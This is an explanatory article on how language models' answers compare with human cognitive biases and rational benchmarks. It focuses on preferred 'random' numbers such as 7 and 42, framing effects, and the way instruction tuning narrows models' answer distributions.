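# Human-like cognitive biases and number preferences in language models

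## What the experiments compare: people, rational agents and language models

Large language models are programs that write text by predicting it, which they learn to do from text that people have written. Since the early 2020s, psychologists, economists and computer scientists have asked these programs the questions they normally ask human subjects, to see whether the answers show the same quirks, such as favoring certain numbers, being generous in games about money and misjudging probabilities.

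Amos Azaria's *ChatGPT* (2023), subtitled "More Human-Like Than Computer-Like, but Not Necessarily in a Good Way", was one of the early papers on this topic. It makes three claims about the chatbot, which OpenAI had released in November 2022. The digits that ChatGPT produced closely followed people's favourite numbers, with 7 the most frequent in both cases. In several social experiments, its answers were much closer to people's than to those of fully rational agents, the imaginary decision-makers of economic theory who always make the best choice. It also showed several biases that were already known in people. Azaria, who works at Ariel University in Israel, attributed all this to training, since ChatGPT had learned from human data and then from human feedback. The paper first appeared as a one-page abstract in the proceedings of the Cognitive Science Society's 2023 conference. A six-page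 version with almost the same abstract, *ChatGPT* (2023), followed in November at ICTAI, an IEEE conference on artificial intelligence tools.

The claim about social experiments compares how far a model is from people with how far it is from rational agents. A model could be closer to people than to rational agents and still behave very differently from people. To judge the claim, readers need to know what counts as a model's answer and what the researcher compares it with.

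### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the example "So long and thanks for". In a simplified version with four candidates, "all" has a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write, the model draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and computes new probabilities for the next one. A user's prompt is the text that the model continues. Questions work as prompts because answers tend to follow questions in the training text.

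An experimenter usually cares about a few possible answers and can ignore the rest of the vocabulary. The answer distribution is the set of probabilities that a model gives to each possible answer to one fixed prompt, and the most probable of them is the modal answer. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, a study of how models choose numbers, sets out the calculation. For a model that writes its digits one at a time, the probability of the answer 17 is

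P(17) = P("1" | prompt) × P("7" | prompt, "1") × P(stop | prompt, "17")

The last factor is the probability that the model writes nothing more. Without it, the probability of the answer 1 would also include every case where the model goes on to write 17. Most researchers estimate the distribution instead of calculating it, by asking a model the same question about a hundred times and counting the answers. The estimate is affected by chance and by the sampling settings.

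One of those settings is temperature, which makes the draws more or less varied. Behind the probabilities are raw scores, one for each token, and the program divides every score u by the temperature τ before it converts the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(u_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(u_j / τ)

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59 and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95, while a temperature of 10 makes the four words almost equally likely, between 0.23 and 0.27. The words keep the same ranking at each temperature. The temperature therefore matters a good deal when a researcher reports that a model nearly always gives a certain answer, because a low setting makes a mild preference of 0.44 to 0.33 look nearly unanimous.

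Models also differ in their training. A base model has learned only to predict text. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of an early GPT model that was prompted to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and continued with another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. That is a reasonable guess at the next line in a list of exercises, but it doesn't answer the request. To get a usable answer from a base model, an experimenter has to write the prompt so that an answer is the natural continuation. Ansari did this by giving two questions with their answers, then a third question followed by "A:" and nothing else.

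An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further to follow requests, first on a large collection of instructions with suitable responses and then, usually, on human judgements about which of two responses is better. The ChatGPT of 2023 was instruction-tuned. A reasoning model is trained further still, typically on problems with checkable answers, such as maths problems, and writes out intermediate thinking before it answers.

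That habit complicates the measurement. When Ansari asked Qwen3-0.6B, a small model with a reasoning mode, for a number, the probability that it would begin with a block of reasoning was 0.99965, so almost no probability was left for a digit. Ansari closed the block in advance and measured the model with its reasoning off, so the results may not apply to the default mode. Written reasoning also may not remove biases. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) compared reasoning models from four families with matched non-reasoning models on 30 test items and found no evidence that the reasoning models were less biased.

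### Heuristics, biases and effects

A heuristic is a shortcut for judging or choosing that uses less information than a full calculation. *Humanlike Cognitive Patterns as Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models* (Tang and Kejriwal, 2024), a review of the early research, gives the example of availability, in which people judge how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. Someone who has just seen a plane crash on the news will probably overrate the danger of flying. The same shortcut usually saves effort and does little harm.

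A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgements or choices from a stated standard of correctness or consistency. In hindsight bias, for example, people see an event as more predictable after it has happened than it was. The standard has to be stated because the same behaviour can be a bias under one request and harmless under another. A steady preference for 7 is a bias if the request is for a random number from 1 to 10, because each number should have the same chance, but not if the request is for a favourite number.

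The term "cognitive effect" is broader and covers any regular pattern in performance on a mental task, whether or not it is an error. In the content effect, for example, people reason better about believable situations than about abstract or unrealistic ones. *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2024) cites earlier work that found the same effect in language models.

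The heuristic is the hardest of these to establish in a model. A model's answers can show a bias or an effect directly, but saying that a shortcut produced them is a claim about the mechanism. Tang and Kejriwal therefore prefer to speak of cognitive "patterns" in models, since whatever produces them clearly differs from what happens in a brain.

### The rational benchmark and the human benchmark

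The rational benchmark is the answer that logic, probability theory or self-interested payoff maximisation prescribes for a task. These standards can be quite different. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, who gave models reasoning puzzles, call an agent rational if it follows the rules of logic and probability. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), who study economic decisions in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, set a more demanding standard. Beliefs must change with new information as Bayes' law requires, and choices must fit expected utility theory, in which an agent puts a value on each outcome, weights it by its probability and takes the option with the highest total. In games about dividing money, "rational" usually means keeping as much as possible for oneself. This is a much narrower idea, because generosity violates neither logic nor probability theory.

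The human benchmark is the distribution of answers that a sample of people gave to the same task. Researchers often reduce it to the majority's answer, as Bini and colleagues do, which leaves out everyone who answered differently. The variation in human answers also comes from differences between people, whereas repeated answers from one model to the same prompt vary only because of random sampling.

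The two benchmarks, people's choices and a rational agent's, differ on a pair of questions that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 and that Bini and colleagues put to language models. In the first question, a person has received $1,000 and must choose between A, an even chance of winning another $1,000 or nothing, and B, a certain $500. Most people choose B. In the second, the person has received $2,000 and must choose between C, an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing, and D, a certain loss of $500. Most people choose C.

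Once the starting sum is added in, A and C are the same gamble, ending with either $1,000 or $2,000, and B and D both end with $1,500. Expected utility theory allows an agent to prefer either the certain sum or the gamble, but not to prefer the certain sum when the outcomes are described as gains and the gamble when they are described as losses.

| Answers | What the agent ends up with | Fits expected utility? | Fits the human majority? |
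|---|---|---|---|
| B, then D | $1,500 both times | Yes | No |
| A, then C | The gamble both times | Yes | No |
| B, then C | $1,500, then the gamble | No | Yes |
| A, then D | The gamble, then $1,500 | No | No |

A model given only the first question that answered B would match both benchmarks, since B is the popular choice and also what a cautious expected-utility agent would choose. Only the second question can separate the two benchmarks. Even then, an agent that is exactly indifferent between the gamble and the certain sum can give any of the four pairs of answers without contradiction, so one pair is weak evidence compared with a stable pattern over many trials.

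Researchers disagree about which answers to call human-like. Bini and colleagues use the term only for answers that depart from the rational one in the way most people do. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi also include correct answers with sound reasoning. They gave seven models twelve tasks, ten times each, and found GPT-4 the most human-like, at 73.3 percent of answers. But 69.2 percentage points of that were correct, well-reasoned answers and only about 4 were typical human errors, so GPT-4 would hardly count as human-like under Bini and colleagues' definition.

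Some model answers also fall in the last row of the table. On Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi's tasks, GPT-3.5, from the family of models behind the first ChatGPT, made the typical human error in 21.7 percent of its answers. Another 40.8 percent were wrong in ways not typical of people, so most of its irrational answers on these tasks were not human-like.

The rational benchmark can be disputed. Most people who hear that some of the guests have left infer that others are still there, but this does not follow in formal logic. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) tested models on questions where formal logic and everyday interpretation lead to different answers. Reasoning models tended to give the formal answer, while non-reasoning models tended to give the everyday one. Whether the everyday answer is a bias depends on whether the question was meant as an exercise in logic,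 which a short prompt may not make clear.

### Advice, purchases and simulated subjects

More than a billion people use ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), and outside work the largest category of use is asking for information or clarification. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports that about half of all messages in the company's 2025 data were of this kind. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, a Pew Research Center report (Yam, 2026), lists making one's own diagnosis among the reasons Americans give for consulting chatbots about health. For advice like this, comparing the chatbot with a rational agent matters more than comparing it with people. If a chatbot overestimates the probability of a rare but memorable disease just as its user does, it won't correct the user's mistake and may well make them more confident in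 it.

Models have also begun to act for people, most visibly as shopping agents. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's shopping features are available to more than 700 million weekly users. It also cites an experiment, Magentic Marketplace, in which agents favoured the first offer so strongly that a fast response was worth 10 to 30 times as much to a seller as quality. The paper argues that such biases are easier to exploit than human ones because they are uniform. A sales trick works on only some human shoppers, but one that works on a model may work on every purchase the model makes.

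Experience with human customers is only a partial guide to how these agents choose. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) measures the pull of a marketing cue by the extra price it can offset in an agent's choice. The agents responded selectively to such cues, and their responses were "not a simple copy of the human profile". Tests for known human weaknesses could therefore miss weaknesses that only the models have.

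Social scientists use models as "silicon participants", simulated subjects who answer surveys and take part in experiments. Here resembling people matters more than being rational, and a model that always answered rationally would be useless. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026) points out that a model needs to resemble people only when researchers use it to draw conclusions about people, rather than to study how AI itself behaves. The simulated answers also change with the wording of the prompt and the order of the options.

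The evidence on how well models stand in for people is mixed. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) calls them fragile as descriptions of a population, though they can forecast treatment effects (the changes in people's answers that an experimental intervention causes) across large collections of social-science experiments. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reaches a more cautious conclusion, that models recover some findings and the direction of some effects but can distort their size. On Kahneman and Tversky's questions, for example, a model might badly misjudge what share of people take the certain $500 and still correctly predict that fewer people choose certainty when the question is about losses.

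## Which numbers people and language models pick

### Why people say 7

In a study published in 1976, the psychologists Michael Kubovy and Joseph Psotka asked 558 passersby to name the first number from 0 to 9 that they thought of. Ansari reports that 7 made up 28.4 percent of the 1,770 answers from this study and three earlier ones. If people chose evenly, each digit would get 10 percent.

Kubovy and Psotka proposed that people try to give an answer that looks spontaneous, so they avoid digits that someone might pick for an obvious reason. The digits 0 and 1 are at the end of the range, and 5 is the traditional midpoint. The digits 2, 4, 6 and 8 are even, and 3, 6 and 9 are multiples of 3, which leaves only 7.

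The two psychologists offered this list as a conjecture, but their other experiments give the general idea some support. Grigoriev (2024), in *Indicators of the human origin of numbers*, reviews research on how people make up numbers and reports that the share of people choosing 7 fell to 16.6 percent when the experimenters mentioned 7 as an example of a possible answer. According to the newsletter The Ruffian, it fell to 17 percent when the range was 6 to 15, where 7 is the second number. When people were asked for a number in the 20s, 27.7 percent chose 27, but only 15.5 percent chose 77 when asked for a number in the 70s. Kubovy and Psotka thought 77 looked trite.

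Some details fit less well. A share of 17 percent is clearly above 10 percent, so people still favored 7 after both changes. 27 is a multiple of 3, so the listed reasons should have ruled it out. Perhaps people look only at the last digit.

Gauvrit and Delahaye (2011), in *A short note on number preference*, describe a mathematical version of the same idea, by Griffiths and Tenenbaum. A random process is equally likely to produce any of the ten digits, so that probability gives no reason to prefer one. Someone who wants to look random therefore considers the reverse question: given the digit x, how likely is it that it came from a random process and not from a simple rule, such as taking the first number in the list? Bayes' rule gives the answer:

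P(random | x) = P(x | random) P(random) / [P(x | random) P(random) + P(x | rule) P(rule)]

Since P(x | random) is always 0.1, the best choice is the digit that a rule is least likely to produce. Suppose, for illustration, that random processes and rules are equally likely beforehand, and that rules produce 0 20 percent of the time and 7 only 2 percent of the time. The probability that the choice was random is then 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.2) = 0.33 for 0 and 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.02) = 0.83 for 7. In Griffiths and Tenenbaum's model, 7 is the only digit with none of the properties that the model assumes people notice, such as being even, being a power of 2 or being at the end of the range.

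However, number preferences vary between countries even though arithmetic is the same everywhere. Gauvrit and Delahaye cite studies in which 9 was more popular than 7 in Nigeria and 3 was the favourite in Turkey, and lottery players in Taiwan preferred 8 to 7. They suggest combining the two explanations, with culture influencing which properties of a number people notice.

### Favourite numbers and random numbers

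Liking a number is different from picking it as random, though researchers often discuss the two together. Nelson (2013) compared them in *The Consistency of Random Numbers* by asking one group of people for their favourite number between 1 and 100 and another group for a random one.

A number's popularity as a favourite had a correlation of 0.48 with its popularity as a random pick, so it accounts for only about 23 percent of the variation in random picks. Favourites were also smaller, averaging 30.7 against 46.9 for random picks, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (t(565) = 7.01). Popular favourites included 7, 13 and 42. Among the random picks, 5, 67 and 69 tied for first place, but the order at the top means little because the sample was small. The test statistic implies 567 people in total, so if the groups were about equal, each had fewer than three people per number on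 average.

### The digits ChatGPT made up

Borji (2023) explains in *A Categorical Archive of ChatGPT Failures* that Azaria's experiment counted how often each digit appeared when ChatGPT made up digits for difficult arithmetic it could not do. Azaria compared these frequencies with people's favourite numbers, not with the numbers people pick as random, but ChatGPT's digits were neither favourites nor random picks.

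Borji gives an example of this kind of failure. The product of 16, 38, 42, 22, 20 and 19 is 213,480,960, but ChatGPT answered 164,079,320. ChatGPT's answer has the right number of digits and the right final 0, but every other digit is wrong.

Correct arithmetic would not normally favour 7, because products begin more often with small digits than with large ones and end more often in even digits than in odd ones. The peak at 7 therefore probably came from the model, but it is less clear evidence that the model resembles people. Azaria calls the correlation with favourite numbers "very high", but it has only ten data points, one for each digit, so the shared peak can account for much of it. Because 7 also leads when people name the first digit that comes to mind, the match at 7 can't show whether ChatGPT's digits resembled what people like or what people think looks spontaneous.

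### Asking for one random number

Coronado-Blázquez (2025), in *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, asked six models for random numbers in the ranges 1–5, 1–10 and 1–100, using seven languages and six temperatures from 0.1 to 2.0. Each combination was run in 100 separate calls, for 75,600 in total.

For numbers from 1 to 5, the most common answers were 3 and 4. From 1 to 10, the most common answer was usually 7, which made up about 80 percent of the answers from Gemini 2.0, GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4. From 1 to 100, the most common answers were 37, 47 and 73. To check whether 100 calls were enough for this range, Coronado-Blázquez also ran 1,000 calls per temperature with GPT-4o-mini in English. At a temperature of 0.8, the first 100 calls produced 8 different numbers, and the longer run added only 2 more. A uniform random generator would produce about 63 different numbers in 100 draws and nearly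 always all 100 in 1,000.

The language of the prompt made a difference. For 1 to 10, DeepSeek-R1's most frequent answer in Chinese was 5, and Llama 3.1's was 8 in both Chinese and Russian. For 1 to 5, Gemini preferred 1 in Japanese, although models otherwise avoided the ends of the range. At a temperature of 2.0, Gemini's share of 7s ranged widely:

| Language of the prompt | Share of 7s from Gemini 2.0 (1 to 10) |
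|---|---|
| English | 100% |
| Hindi | 92% |
| Russian | 80% |
| French | 57% |
| Spanish | 54% |
| Japanese | 34% |

Coronado-Blázquez attributes these differences to the training text in each language. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. Llama chose 8 in both Chinese and Russian, and the preference for 8 among Taiwanese lottery players would not explain the Russian result.

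DeepSeek-R1 was the only reasoning model of the six, and it sometimes wrote for several minutes before it gave a number. In more than 60 percent of calls it suggested a Python random-number function, and it then often stated a result, although it could not run code. It imagined dice, coins or a spinner about equally often. In around 30 percent of calls it proposed the current date or time, which it could not look up, and about as often it used "personal" details such as a birthday.

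In one answer, R1 made up seven coin flips and turned them into a binary number from 0 to 127, with a rule that added 1 to any result up to 99 and subtracted 28 from any higher one. The answer wrongly described every number as equally likely. Even with real flips, the numbers from 72 to 99 would be twice as likely as the others, because each can come up in two ways.

In about 60 percent of calls, R1 at some point dropped the methods and just named a number, often mentioning well-known choices such as 42 or 73. In an example that Coronado-Blázquez prints in full, it proposed more than 30 numbers before it settled on 43. It described 42 as "too cliché" and 10 as "too obvious", and rejected a string of small numbers as too low.

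This looks a lot like Kubovy and Psotka's description of people. But the written reasoning is weak evidence of how the model chose its answer, because the final number often differed from the one reached in the reasoning. The reasoning also did little to even out the answers. R1's were among the most varied of the six models', but they still had clear peaks, usually at 3 for the short range and at 7 for 1 to 10.

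### Newer models

Models available in 2026 still give some answers more often than others. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) tested 165 models in four languages with prompts that asked for one-word answers, including a request for a random number between 1 and 100. Across all the prompts, the median entropy of the answers, a measure of their variety, was 1.0 bit, the same as for a fair coin flip. Choosing evenly among 100 numbers would give 6.6 bits.

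The Chinese blogger 数字生命卡兹克 (2026) reports some of the individual results, from 30 requests per model, in *AI说不出的随机数，成了鉴别套壳大模型最好的照妖镜*. Claude Sonnet 5 mostly answered 47 and Llama 3.3 mostly 53, while Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times. The blogger also asked Claude Fable 5 once and got 73, but one answer can't establish a preference.

These habits differ enough between models that Bruckner uses them as a fingerprint. A customer who buys access to a model through a reseller could ask it a few questions to check that the reseller is not supplying a different one. The fingerprints matched models to the right family 59.5 percent of the time, compared with 18.4 percent by chance.

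A model's favourite number can also change between versions. An informal test, *LLMs have favorites numbers*, found that GPT-3.5 Turbo picked 47 most often in April 2024, whereas another group's experiment in October 2023 had found 42. Models agree more on shorter ranges. Imperatrice (2026), in *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude… pourquoi les IA choisissent-elles si souvent le nombre 17 ?*, reports that all three chatbots tend to pick 17 when a user asks for a number between 1 and 30.

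Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested GPT-4o, a model from 2024, with 200 calls per task. Asked to pick a number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78 percent of calls, and from 1 to 10 it answered 7 in 97 percent. It also said heads in 85 percent of coin flips, so the problem is not specific to numbers. When told not to pick 42, it answered 37 in 52 percent of calls.

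*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) reports that sufficiently powerful models can produce fairly random numbers by using tools, or by working through the steps of a pseudo-random number generator in their written reasoning. Such a generator computes a random-looking sequence from a starting value, called the seed. Doing this in text takes a lot of computation, and the model also has to keep track of its place in the sequence from one request to the next.

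### Long sequences of digits

Psychologists also ask people for long strings of random digits, a task on which ChatGPT behaved quite differently. *A Comparison of Large Language Model and Human Performance* (Harrison, 2024) compared 10,000 sequences from GPT-3.5 with those of 37 people in an earlier study. The people had chosen when to stop. GPT-3.5's first sequences were too short to analyse, so Harrison gave it target lengths modelled on the human ones, which averaged around 269 digits.

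The preference for 7 disappeared. The most frequent digit was 2, with 10.3 percent, and the least frequent was 9, with 9.9 percent. The order of the digits was much less random:

| Share of neighbouring pairs | Truly random digits | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same digit twice (4, 4) | 0.100 | 0.076 | 0.001 |
| One step up (4, 5) | 0.090 | 0.154 | 0.063 |
| One step down (5, 4) | 0.090 | 0.169 | 0.078 |

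People are known to avoid repeats. In an experiment that Grigoriev cites, 70 percent of respondents wrote 25 digits without ever repeating one immediately, which should happen by chance only about 8 percent of the time. In a sequence of 269 digits, chance would produce about 27 immediate repeats and the people in the comparison about 20, but GPT-3.5 would produce only about one in every four such sequences. GPT-3.5 was closer to chance than people in its steps up and down, though it used too few of them and people used too many. Harrison's description of ChatGPT as better than people at avoiding patterns is therefore fair for steps, but not for repeats, where GPT-3.5 was much less random than people.

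A likely reason for the even digit counts is that a model writing a sequence has its earlier digits as context. If 7 has come up several times, a different digit becomes more likely. In separate calls, the model doesn't have its earlier answers. Jang and colleagues found a similar contrast when they asked GPT-4o to sample from stated distributions, such as an even choice from 1 to 5. The total variation distance from the requested distribution averaged 0.52 when each answer came from a separate call, but was only 0.03 when GPT-4o wrote a whole list of answers in one call. People also tend to use all the available digits before repeating one, so an even count is not in itself unlike human behaviour.

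### What matches people and what does not

When picking single numbers, people and models share more than a preference for 7. Both rarely pick numbers near the ends of the range. Only 2.2 percent of Kubovy and Psotka's respondents chose 1, and only two of Coronado-Blázquez's six models ever chose a number below 20 or above 90 when picking from 1 to 100. There are exceptions, such as a model in Jang and colleagues' tests that chose 1 most often when picking from 1 to 100. People and models also often pick numbers like 37 and 73. In a YouTube channel's survey of 200,000 people, cited by Coronado-Blázquez, 7, 37, 73 and 77 were common choices and multiples of 10 were the least common. The three models in *LLMs have favorites numbers* also rarely chose multiples of 10 and often chose numbers ending in 7.

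People and models may pick these numbers for different reasons. In Kubovy and Psotka's explanation, people avoid the midpoint, but models asked for a number from 1 to 5 usually answer 3, which is the midpoint, and Ansari's measurements show almost no midpoint avoidance at any range. The popularity of 42 doesn't fit a search for spontaneous-looking numbers either. It is famous as the answer to the meaning of life in Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, and in Nelson's data it stood out as a favourite number, not as a random one. A model that answers 42 when asked for a random number may be reproducing a number that people like to mention.

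Models also choose larger numbers than people do. Most of the models Coronado-Blázquez tested favoured the upper half of the range from 1 to 100. Coronado-Blázquez describes this as a human bias too, but cites no study of it, and the human evidence suggests a preference for smaller numbers. The mean random number in Nelson's comparison was 46.9, slightly below the 50.5 expected if every number were equally likely. Towse, Loetscher and Brugger (2014) found in *Not all numbers are equal* that adults generating random sequences from 1 to 10 preferred small numbers, though children preferred relatively large ones.

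People and language models differ most in how often they pick their favourite number. The Ruffian reports a test in which the advertising consultancy Springboards asked three chatbots 100 times each for a random number between 1 and 10. GPT answered 7 in 92 cases, Claude in 90 and Gemini in all 100. Among people choosing from ten digits, 28.4 percent picked 7. A fair generator would pick it 10 percent of the time, which is about 18 points below people, while GPT is more than 60 points above them. By this measure the generator is closer to people than GPT is, even though GPT has the same favourite number as people.

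Part of the gap may come from comparing many people with one model. If someone could answer the question 100 times with no memory of earlier answers, they might also say 7 nearly every time. But three chatbots from different companies all gave the same number most often, while more than 70 percent of people chose something other than 7.

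## How training produces the preference for certain numbers

A model's favourite numbers could come from its training text, instruction tuning, the sampling settings or a quirk in the network's internal calculations. Azaria attributed ChatGPT's habits to human data and human feedback, but an experiment on one finished chatbot can't separate the effects of the two. Later studies mostly use open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, often from both before and after tuning.

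### Number frequencies in text

The simplest explanation is that models repeat the numbers they have read most often. *Frequency of occurrence of numbers in the World Wide Web* (Dorogovtsev, Mendes and Oliveira) reports how many pages Google found for each number up to 100,000 in December 2004. The number 1 appeared on 4.71 billion of the 8.06 billion pages Google covered, and larger numbers were generally rarer. Numbers ending in 0 were much more common than their neighbours. Numbers with strong associations also stood out, but less, with 777 appearing 1.65 times as often as ordinary numbers near it and 666 appearing 1.25 times as often.

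A model that chose numbers by these frequencies would answer 1 most often, and would prefer 10, 20 and 30 to the numbers around them. Chat models do nearly the opposite, and they also tend to prefer larger numbers, even when the question doesn't mention randomness. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (Blumer, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) asked five models which of two numbers they preferred, using 200 pairs of numbers from 0 to 999 and 50 wordings of the question. Depending on the model, they chose the larger number 70 to 79 percent of the time.

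Number frequencies do affect how models do arithmetic. In many collections of real-world numbers, small first digits are more common than large ones, a pattern known as Benford's law. The share of numbers that begin with the digit d is

P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

which gives 30.1 percent for 1 and only 4.6 percent for 9. Shao, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Benford's Curse*, found a similar pattern in the 22.4 terabytes of text behind OLMo-2, an open model. They then gave six open models problems whose correct answers contained every digit equally often. Mistral-7B wrote too many small digits, with 1 often above 12 percent instead of 10, and too few 8s and 9s. In its wrong answers, the first wrong digit was even more likely to be small.

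This bias can't explain the preference for 7, because it produces too many 1s. ChatGPT's made-up digits don't fit it either, because they peaked at 7.

However, the frequency that matters for prediction may be how often each number follows a request for a random one, rather than how often it appears overall. People presumably favour 7, 37 and 42 when they answer such requests in writing too, even if 1 is more common in other text. Base models give some idea of how much of the preference comes from these written answers.

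### Calculating the probability of every answer

In an October 2026 study, Ansari compared base and tuned versions of the same models without relying on samples of their answers. The study covered 18 lines of open-weight models, none with more than 8 billion parameters (the values a network learns in training). Each model had to give a random integer from 1 to N, where N was 5, 10, 20, 30 or 100.

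Ansari starts from the probability of each integer, calculated token by token as described earlier. Many models have different tokens for a number with and without a space in front, so the calculation covers both spellings and adds them. The sum over all integers from 1 to N is the probability that the model gives a bare, valid number at all. Dividing by this sum gives the distribution among valid answers:

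Q(n) = P(n) / [P(1) + P(2) + … + P(N)]

The last step is to compare Q with an even distribution, in which every integer has a probability of 1/N, by total variation distance:

TV = ½ Σ |Q(n) − 1/N|

This distance is the share of the probability that would have to move to other numbers to make the distribution even. It also equals the total excess probability of the numbers above their fair share, so it is easy to check by hand.

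Google's gemma-3-4b is the most extreme case. An even distribution over the numbers 1 to 30 would give each a probability of 0.0333. The base model gave 17 slightly less than that, 0.0306, and its most probable answer was 5, at 0.060. Its total distance from an even distribution was 0.135. After tuning, the probability of 17 was 0.9996. No other number was above 0.0333, so the total distance was 0.9996 − 0.0333 = 0.966, just below the maximum for 30 numbers, 1 − 1/30 = 0.967.

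As a check, Ansari collected 5,000 ordinary replies from Qwen3-0.6B. The model's most common answer, 15, had a calculated probability of 0.579 and made up 0.587 of the valid replies. Renda, Hopkins and Carbin had already used the same general approach in 2023, scoring the probabilities of candidate answers in *Can LLMs Generate Random Numbers?*, as Huang and Liu (2026) point out in *When Every Choice Is Correct*.

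### Before and after instruction tuning

In 15 model lines, both the base and the tuned version gave usable answers, and in all 15 the tuned version was further from an even distribution. These are six of the pairs:

| Model line | Distance before tuning (1 to 30) | Distance after tuning | Favourite before | Favourite after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-4b | 0.135 | 0.966 | 5 | 17 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.445 | 0.960 | 17 | 15 |
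| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.235 | 0.910 | 17 | 23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.107 | 0.623 | 25 | 14 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.063 | 0.520 | 19 | 17 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.145 | 0.260 | 17 | 17 |

Tuning made the models' choices narrower, but it did not give them a common favourite. Only three of the 15 model lines kept their base version's favourite. The probability of 17 rose in ten lines and fell in five. In Qwen3-1.7B it fell from 0.178 to 0.0004, although 17 had been the base version's first choice.

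In short ranges, most base and tuned models share the same favourite number. For 1 to 10, the favourite was 7 in 11 of 16 base models and in 28 of 33 measurements of tuned models (Ansari measured most of the tuned models with two prompt formats). For 1 to 5, it was 3 in 13 of the 16 and in 30 of the 33. The preference for 7 therefore seems to start as a mild tendency in ordinary text prediction, which tuning then strengthens. Tuned models agree much less on ranges that extend beyond 10. Their most common favourite was 14 for 1 to 20, 17 for 1 to 30 and 42 for 1 to 100, and none of these was the favourite in more than 42 percent of the measurements.

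An earlier study, *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025), found the same for 7 by sampling. It compared the base version of Llama 3.1 with four tuned versions, at 8 and 70 billion parameters, and collected 1,500 random numbers from 0 to 10 from each. The base models chose 7 most often, but by a modest margin. The tuned models were roughly ten or more times further from an even distribution, as measured by a chi-square statistic. Every 70-billion-parameter version was less even than its 8-billion counterpart.

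West and Potts also asked the models for lists of ten numbers. The most common number of repeats in a list was three for the base models, the same as for a real random generator, but zero for the tuned versions. GPT-3.5's strong avoidance of repeats may also have come from tuning, though the Llama results alone are not enough to show this.

Both comparisons are weakened by the fact that base and tuned models need different prompts. Ansari gave the base models two worked examples and the tuned models none, but started the tuned models' replies with "Answer:" so that a number would come next. The examples could have made the base models' answers more varied. A later experiment, described below, avoids this problem by keeping the prompt the same and changing only the network.

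### Do tuned models follow the human strategy?

Kubovy and Psotka's explanation of why people say 7 makes several separately testable predictions. If models learned the human strategy from training, they should avoid the same kinds of numbers that people do.

| Kind of number | On Kubovy and Psotka's list? | Avoided by base models? | Avoided by tuned models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends of the range | Yes | Partly | Almost completely |
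| Even numbers | Yes | Slightly, at 1 to 100 | Clearly only at 1 to 100 |
| Multiples of 3 | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| Midpoint | Perhaps | No | Slightly, at 1 to 100 |
| Multiples of 10 | No | No | Almost completely |

The results for the ends of the range fit best. Base models gave 1 and N between 0.30 and 0.60 times as often as the average number in between, and tuned models almost never gave them. This is also further evidence against overall text frequency as the cause, since 1 is so common in text. However, the base models' prompt may have contributed to their low rates, because its worked examples asked for numbers from 1 to 7 and from 1 to 12 and gave the answers 4 and 9, neither at an end of its range.

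To test for a preference for odd numbers, Ansari removed each model's favourite number, the ends of the range and all multiples of 5, then compared the remaining odd and even numbers. Without this step, a model that always answers 17 would appear to prefer odd numbers in general. For 1 to 100, the typical tuned model still gave odd numbers about twice as much probability as even ones, and 27 of 33 measurements favoured odd numbers. For 1 to 20 and 1 to 30, only 21 of 33 did, which could easily be chance.

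It is harder to tell whether tuned models avoid multiples of 3. The models favour primes over other odd numbers, but 13 of the 16 odd composite numbers below 100 that aren't multiples of 5 are multiples of 3, so a preference for primes would look almost the same as avoiding multiples of 3. Blumer and colleagues used numbers up to 999, and primes won 60 to 73 percent of their comparisons with non-primes. But the non-primes included even numbers and multiples of 5, so the result doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

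The prediction that models avoid the midpoint fails, as the popularity of 3 in the range 1 to 5 showed. The tuned models chose the middle slightly less often than average only in the range 1 to 100.

Tuning seems to create the avoidance of round numbers, since base models show little or none of it. For 1 to 100, base models gave the multiples of 10 (excluding 100) 0.92 of their fair share, while the median for tuned models was 0.00. For odd multiples of 5, the figure fell from 1.10 in base models to 0.16 in tuned models.

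Part of that drop probably arises because the models give so few different answers. A model that nearly always answers 42 will rarely pick from any group that doesn't include 42. Only nine multiples of 10 lie between 1 and 100, so even if each model's favourite were chosen at random, most favourites would fall outside the group and the median would be low. Ansari corrects for this with odd numbers but not with round ones. Direct comparisons give weaker support. When Blumer and colleagues paired multiples of 10 with other numbers, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini chose the multiple 37 percent of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it 52 percent of the time. Because there were so few such pairs, none of these figures is significant after correction for the number of tests.

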